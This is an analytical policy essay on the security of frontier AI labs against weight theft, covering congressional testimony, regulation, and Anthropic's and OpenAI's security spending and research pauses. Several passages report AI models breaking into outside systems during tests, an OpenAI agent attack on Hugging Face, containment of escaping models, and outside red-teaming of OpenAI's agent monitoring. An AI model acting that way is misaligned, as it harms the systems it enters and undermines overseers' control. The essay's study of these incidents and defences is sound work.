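On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was not doing enough to protect AI companies from foreign spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, as saying counterintelligence "has lagged way behind." He said the fight against terrorism after September 2001 had drawn away people who would otherwise have tracked Chinese attempts to place spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, thought China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier developers. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, agreed that private companies had become targets, but also criticized Trump for allowing more advanced chips to go to China.

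The witnesses had served presidents of both parties, so their agreement carries some weight, though former security officials rarely call for less security spending. Defense One also reported that recent executive orders direct the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies, but that the White House has set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

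The civilian side has gaps too. In August Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI, the government's center for testing AI models, had no permanent head, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

There is no public figure for how much the government spends on protecting AI developers. Neither Section 6601, the Readiness Act nor Warner's bill provides a sum. Trump's June order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury didn't request money specifically for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget.

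Some government funding for protecting AI developers may be secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* discloses a total request of $81.9 billion for national intelligence but keeps the details classified. That total could easily include a few hundred million dollars for protecting developers. The data centers that Nevo proposes would be harder to hide, since at $20 billion they would equal about a quarter of the request.

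In its November 2026 report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee recalls that a House committee warned in 2012 about telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen want to avoid repeating this with Chinese models. They also recommend sharing threat information, strengthening defenses and penalizing illicit distillation. The Huawei and ZTE example is an even better argument for protecting weights early, because later spending cannot recover stolen weights.

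### Which measures advanced, and who opposed the others

The table sorts the main measures by what they commit someone to do.

| Commitment | In force or under way | Withdrawn, vetoed, lapsed or not enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Khanna's letters | Biden's policy of protecting AI from foreign intelligence, replaced in 2026 |
| Study | NSA guidance under section 6601 | The Readiness Act's fuller playbook |
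| Voluntary help | The June order's testing and clearinghouse; NSPM-11 partnerships | The 2015 law on sharing threat information |
| Duty | SB 53; the EU's AI Act; Pentagon purchasing rules, still to be written | SB 1047; the diffusion rule's control on weights; the FRONTIER Act; Warner's bill |
| Money | No public sum for developers' security | Nevo's sprint, which nobody appears to have put into a bill |

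The federal government has generally adopted cheap measures more readily than expensive ones, with exceptions. Congress let the information-sharing law lapse and did not pass the Readiness Act's fuller study, though neither the law nor the study would have cost much. California and the European Union have imposed binding duties. Most bills fail regardless of cost, and Congress has had only a few months to consider the 2026 bills, so their failure to pass so far is weak evidence of opposition.

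Nobody seems to have introduced a bill in Congress requiring developers to withstand Chinese intelligence operations, even though Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026 and several of the most outspoken hawks chaired committees. Moolenaar was in a good position to propose a binding standard, but the bill he sponsored called for an NSA playbook instead.

The administration has been willing to burden developers. Its June order against Anthropic shut down two models worldwide. Around the same time, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Officials could presumably have pressed developers just as hard to protect model weights better.

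Hardly anyone has publicly opposed protecting weights itself. The measures that failed usually did so because of their other provisions, such as the diffusion rule's limits on chips or SB 1047's liability rules. There is broader resistance to binding rules of any kind, which Trump justifies with the hawks' own argument that the US must stay ahead of China. Alper reports that he has repeatedly stressed this need and played down warnings about AI. Hawks who want binding security rules therefore have to persuade a president who thinks rules will help China win.

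## What developers have spent, delayed or given up for security

No American law sets a minimum level of security for all frontier developers, so the companies mostly decide for themselves how much to buy. Their spending is better evidence of how much they value security than their promises are. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described costly measures in some detail, but Google, Meta and xAI may spend more or less.

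### Why a company may spend too little

Mahmood and Nevo both expect companies to underspend. Jeffrey Ladish gave some of the reasons in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. He accepted that companies want to protect valuable property and that most of their employees don't want a disaster. He thought these motives would get a developer to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but probably not to SL5.

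A company pays the whole cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost a developer $1 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $9 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of theft from 20 to 10 percent is then worth $100 million to the company and $1 billion to the world, including the company. If the measure costs $300 million, the company will not buy it, although the total benefit is more than three times the price.

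Competition also weakens a developer's incentive to tighten security alone. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of losing one to China this year. The chance that China gets at least one is 67 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2 percent, the chance drops only to 60 percent, and that developer may fall behind the other four in the process. If all five cut their risk to 2 percent, the chance drops to about 10 percent. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate.

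Secrecy also weakens the incentive to spend on security. Customers can't leave a company over a theft they never hear about, or reward good security they can't see. Ladish noted that most of the organizations on leaked NSA target lists never appeared in public reports of breaches, and he expected that states had already stolen weights and other important secrets from AI companies. But when a company's own AI agents attack someone else, the victim may announce it. On this reasoning, companies would be more willing to pay to prevent accidents that others will notice than thefts that stay secret.

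Thiergart suggested making security profitable by having the government offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a set security level. That would reward them for protecting people other than their shareholders, but someone would first have to verify that they had reached that level.

### Protections against theft

But companies have spent money on preventing theft. By Ladish's account, Anthropic's security team in 2022 consisted of two part-time people, including him. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. The whole company was also growing quickly, so security may not have taken a larger share of its budget.

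Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and said then that it had more than 100 controls protecting the weights. For example, two people have to authorize access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, as RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend, though it called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

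Anthropic took these measures before it had established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, which is some evidence that it will accept a cost early. But it didn't say how much the measures cost. In its full report on the standard, Anthropic reserved the right to turn them off if it found the model didn't need them.

OpenAI tightened its internal secrecy at about the same time. The Decoder, relaying a Financial Times report, describes "information tenting," which limits employees to projects they have clearance for. Staff working on the o1 model, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric locks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the company also vetted staff more strictly, and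 that the changes sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

These rules resemble the second and third of RAND's levels for protecting methods, so OpenAI seems to have accepted some of the burden that RAND's Dr. Chen would feel. The evidence is thin, however, because the Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the company, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much the rules slow its research. DeepSeek was also an odd reason to hurry, since OpenAI suspected it of distillation, which none of these measures would have prevented.

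Anthropic made a bigger and better documented sacrifice in April 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic described these changes on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but the effort began months before those incidents became known.

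Preventing theft was one of several reasons for Anthropic's security effort. Anthropic thought its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It was also adding infrastructure quickly and using far more AI agents internally than its old monitoring could handle. Because of this work, fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had access before or after, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

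The company could probably afford the engineers' time. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and spent three months on the work, the total would be $37.5 million, about half the reported cost of training GPT-4. Postponing features and research may have cost more. Some of the engineers worked on reliability and privacy, so only part of the $37.5 million counts as spending to prevent theft.

The April effort also delayed Anthropic's most ambitious security projects. In its roadmap, Anthropic moved the deadline for their first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put resources into ordinary improvements first. That was probably sensible, since the hackers who read Microsoft executives' email got in through one neglected account. In the same update, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thinks powerful AI may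 exist.

By October Anthropic had somewhat more encouraging news. It had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and run workloads on it to find out how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not built matching physical security, because it gave other work priority. It was starting to put some of the controls into normal use and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic may therefore have measured part of the slowdown that everyone else in this debate has had to guess, but it has not published a figure.

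### Delays after the summer's break-outs

An attack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused the longest delays that the company has described. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, OpenAI took a week to discover the attack. It then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

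OpenAI also delayed work because of Astra, a more capable model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting and that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run resumed on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

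A spokesperson told reporters that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks." Forlini notes that OpenAI sees selling AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue, so it presumably lost sales because of the delay. The lost time was a small share of a year, though. Two weeks is about 4 percent, while Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown would mean losing about five weeks every year. The largest run waited longer than two weeks and may have come close to five, but much of OpenAI's other work resumed sooner.

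Monitoring may be a larger burden in the long run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, the company can then do only 83 percent as much of that activity as before. This is one of the few published figures for how much a security measure reduces research, but it applies only to the monitored work and varies a good deal between tasks.

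OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. This is encouraging for safety advocates who worry that security rules will slow that research most, because the rules need not do so if a company decides to protect it.

Anthropic had similar delays that summer. After learning that its models had gained access to real systems during tests, it paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still out of use at the end of August. Anthropic attributed the incidents it reported in July to an outside evaluator's system that had mistakenly left internet access open, and said its internal security had not contributed.

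Anthropic has since claimed a larger sacrifice. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), relaying an Axios report of 24 November, says the company delayed the pretraining of a recent model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was meant to strengthen "biztonság," a Hungarian word that can mean either safety or security, so it may have had nothing to do with theft. The article doesn't name the model or give the length of the delay, so the sacrifice may have been large or trivial.

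The table separates these measures by what prompted them.

| Measure | Prompt | Disclosed cost | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for weights, May 2025 | Theft, mainly by attackers not working for a state | None | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's internal secrecy and vetting, 2025 | Copying and espionage | None | Unnamed people close to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's company-wide hardening, from April 2026 | Theft and the spread of AI agents | About 150 engineers moved; most new features paused | Anthropic |
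| OpenAI's pauses, July and August 2026 | Its own agents' attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run; Astra some weeks late | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring, August 2026 | Its own agents | About 20 percent of the computing power it monitors | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's paused tests and training environments, summer 2026 | Its own models' break-ins | Several weeks for the riskier environments | Anthropic |

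OpenAI's record fits the prediction about incentives fairly well. Its clearest delays came after another company announced that it had been attacked. Anthropic's April effort fits less well, because it began before any public embarrassment and was partly about theft. Commercial motives could still explain it, since Mythos was a valuable product that Anthropic was keeping off the open market.

The two kinds of spending also overlap. Blocking outgoing traffic and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access will hinder a Chinese hacker as well as an escaping model. But a bribed engineer with authorized access can get past most of these barriers, and so can one who memorizes a method. Hawks should therefore count the summer's measures as a partial benefit, and should not assume that OpenAI would stop training for two weeks because of a warning about Chinese spies.

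The August measures also cast some doubt on the earlier ones. If OpenAI had kept its internal systems offline by default since 2025, it should not have needed to cut so much research work off from the internet a year later. Perhaps the rule did not cover the research clusters, or staff approved connections too freely. OpenAI's models also used a previously unknown flaw, which could have let them get around the rule even if staff followed it.

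### Promises that Anthropic loosened

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must protect against. It defined them as people who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Given the timing, Anthropic may have been unable to meet the earlier standard, or it may have met it with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. Outsiders cannot tell which is true.

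The change could also weaken protection against outside hackers, who often get in by taking over an employee's account and may then be as hard to stop as the employee would be.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, later argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He pointed out that Claude runs in data centers belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose executives could give a team physical access to the machines, and that ASL-3 promised protection against corporate espionage. Jason Clinton, who leads Anthropic's security team, answered that ASL-3 protections applied to cloud providers' sites too, but that he could not discuss particular partners. A second Anthropic employee said that the policy did not cover this threat because the May change had excluded sophisticated insiders.

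Habryka replied that hardly anyone would call Amazon's staff insiders at Anthropic. If they counted as insiders, he estimated, the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. The employee did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. But he couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to systems rather than to the weights, and said he would argue for clearer wording.

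Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year at only about 6 percent. He also said Anthropic could reasonably leave major American competitors out of the policy if it said so plainly. The confusion over the wording is more worrying, because if Anthropic's own staff are unsure whom the standard covers, outsiders have little chance of judging whether the company meets it.

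Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under the previous version, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, the company had to adopt a higher standard of protection when a model reached a threshold of dangerous ability. The newer documents replace much of this obligation with plans to keep or improve the current protections, but do not guarantee that those protections will stop future attackers.

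This is more candid, because a company controls its own defenses but not how hard others try to break them. But attackers will presumably try harder as models become more valuable, so a company that keeps its defenses the same will become easier to rob without breaking its promise. Anthropic has also given up a rule that would have forced it to buy better security as it made progress. That rule could have been very expensive for a company in a race, so dropping it may have saved more than the April effort cost.

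### What outsiders have checked

Independent assessments cover either what companies have written or what experts believe, and neither kind is an audit. The December 2025 evaluation by Stelling and colleagues is the more systematic. For each company and criterion, they quoted the relevant passage of the safety framework, scored it and explained the score. The median company scored 21 percent in the category that includes protection against theft along with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe.

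Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, compared with Anthropic's 34 percent. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who in other industries check whether a company does what it says. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying the change.

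These scores measure whether a commitment exists on paper, so a developer with excellent security and a short, vague document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues warn that what developers do may differ from what they have written, and that some of the scoring is subjective.

The expert estimates describe more directly what developers do, but less of the evidence behind them is visible. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Both know people in the companies, but neither published a method or said which level each developer had reached. The two guesses are too similar to show whether security improved much in the 15 months between them.

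Even Thiergart's estimate may have been too high, since she said in the same talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 forbids. But both estimates predate Anthropic's April 2026 effort and OpenAI's changes that August, so current security may be better than either estimate. If most developers have since reached SL3, they should be able to stop a skilled criminal group, but they would still be two levels below what RAND recommends against China's best operations.

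No outsider appears to have verified the companies' accounts of their spending, staffing or access controls. Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap from the public, and OpenAI has not quantified its "great cost." Neither company has much reason to invent a delay that customers and staff would notice, so the pauses are more credible than claims about how well the new defenses work. Outside evidence reported by thezvi in October casts some doubt on those defenses. Red-teamers got into Anthropic's Slack months after most teams had met their security goals, although they did so through other companies' software.

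Outside scrutiny of how the companies contain their own models has gone further. According to the same newsletter, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and more work remained. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR of break-ins by its own models.

Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. By 15 December 2026, it plans to propose how governments could support such evaluators and protect their independence. The evaluators could count the people who can reach the weights, try to copy a model out, and report whether the company meets a given security level without publishing details that would help a thief. Anthropic has described their role in terms of catastrophic risk in general, so it is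 not yet clear whether they will test its defenses against theft.
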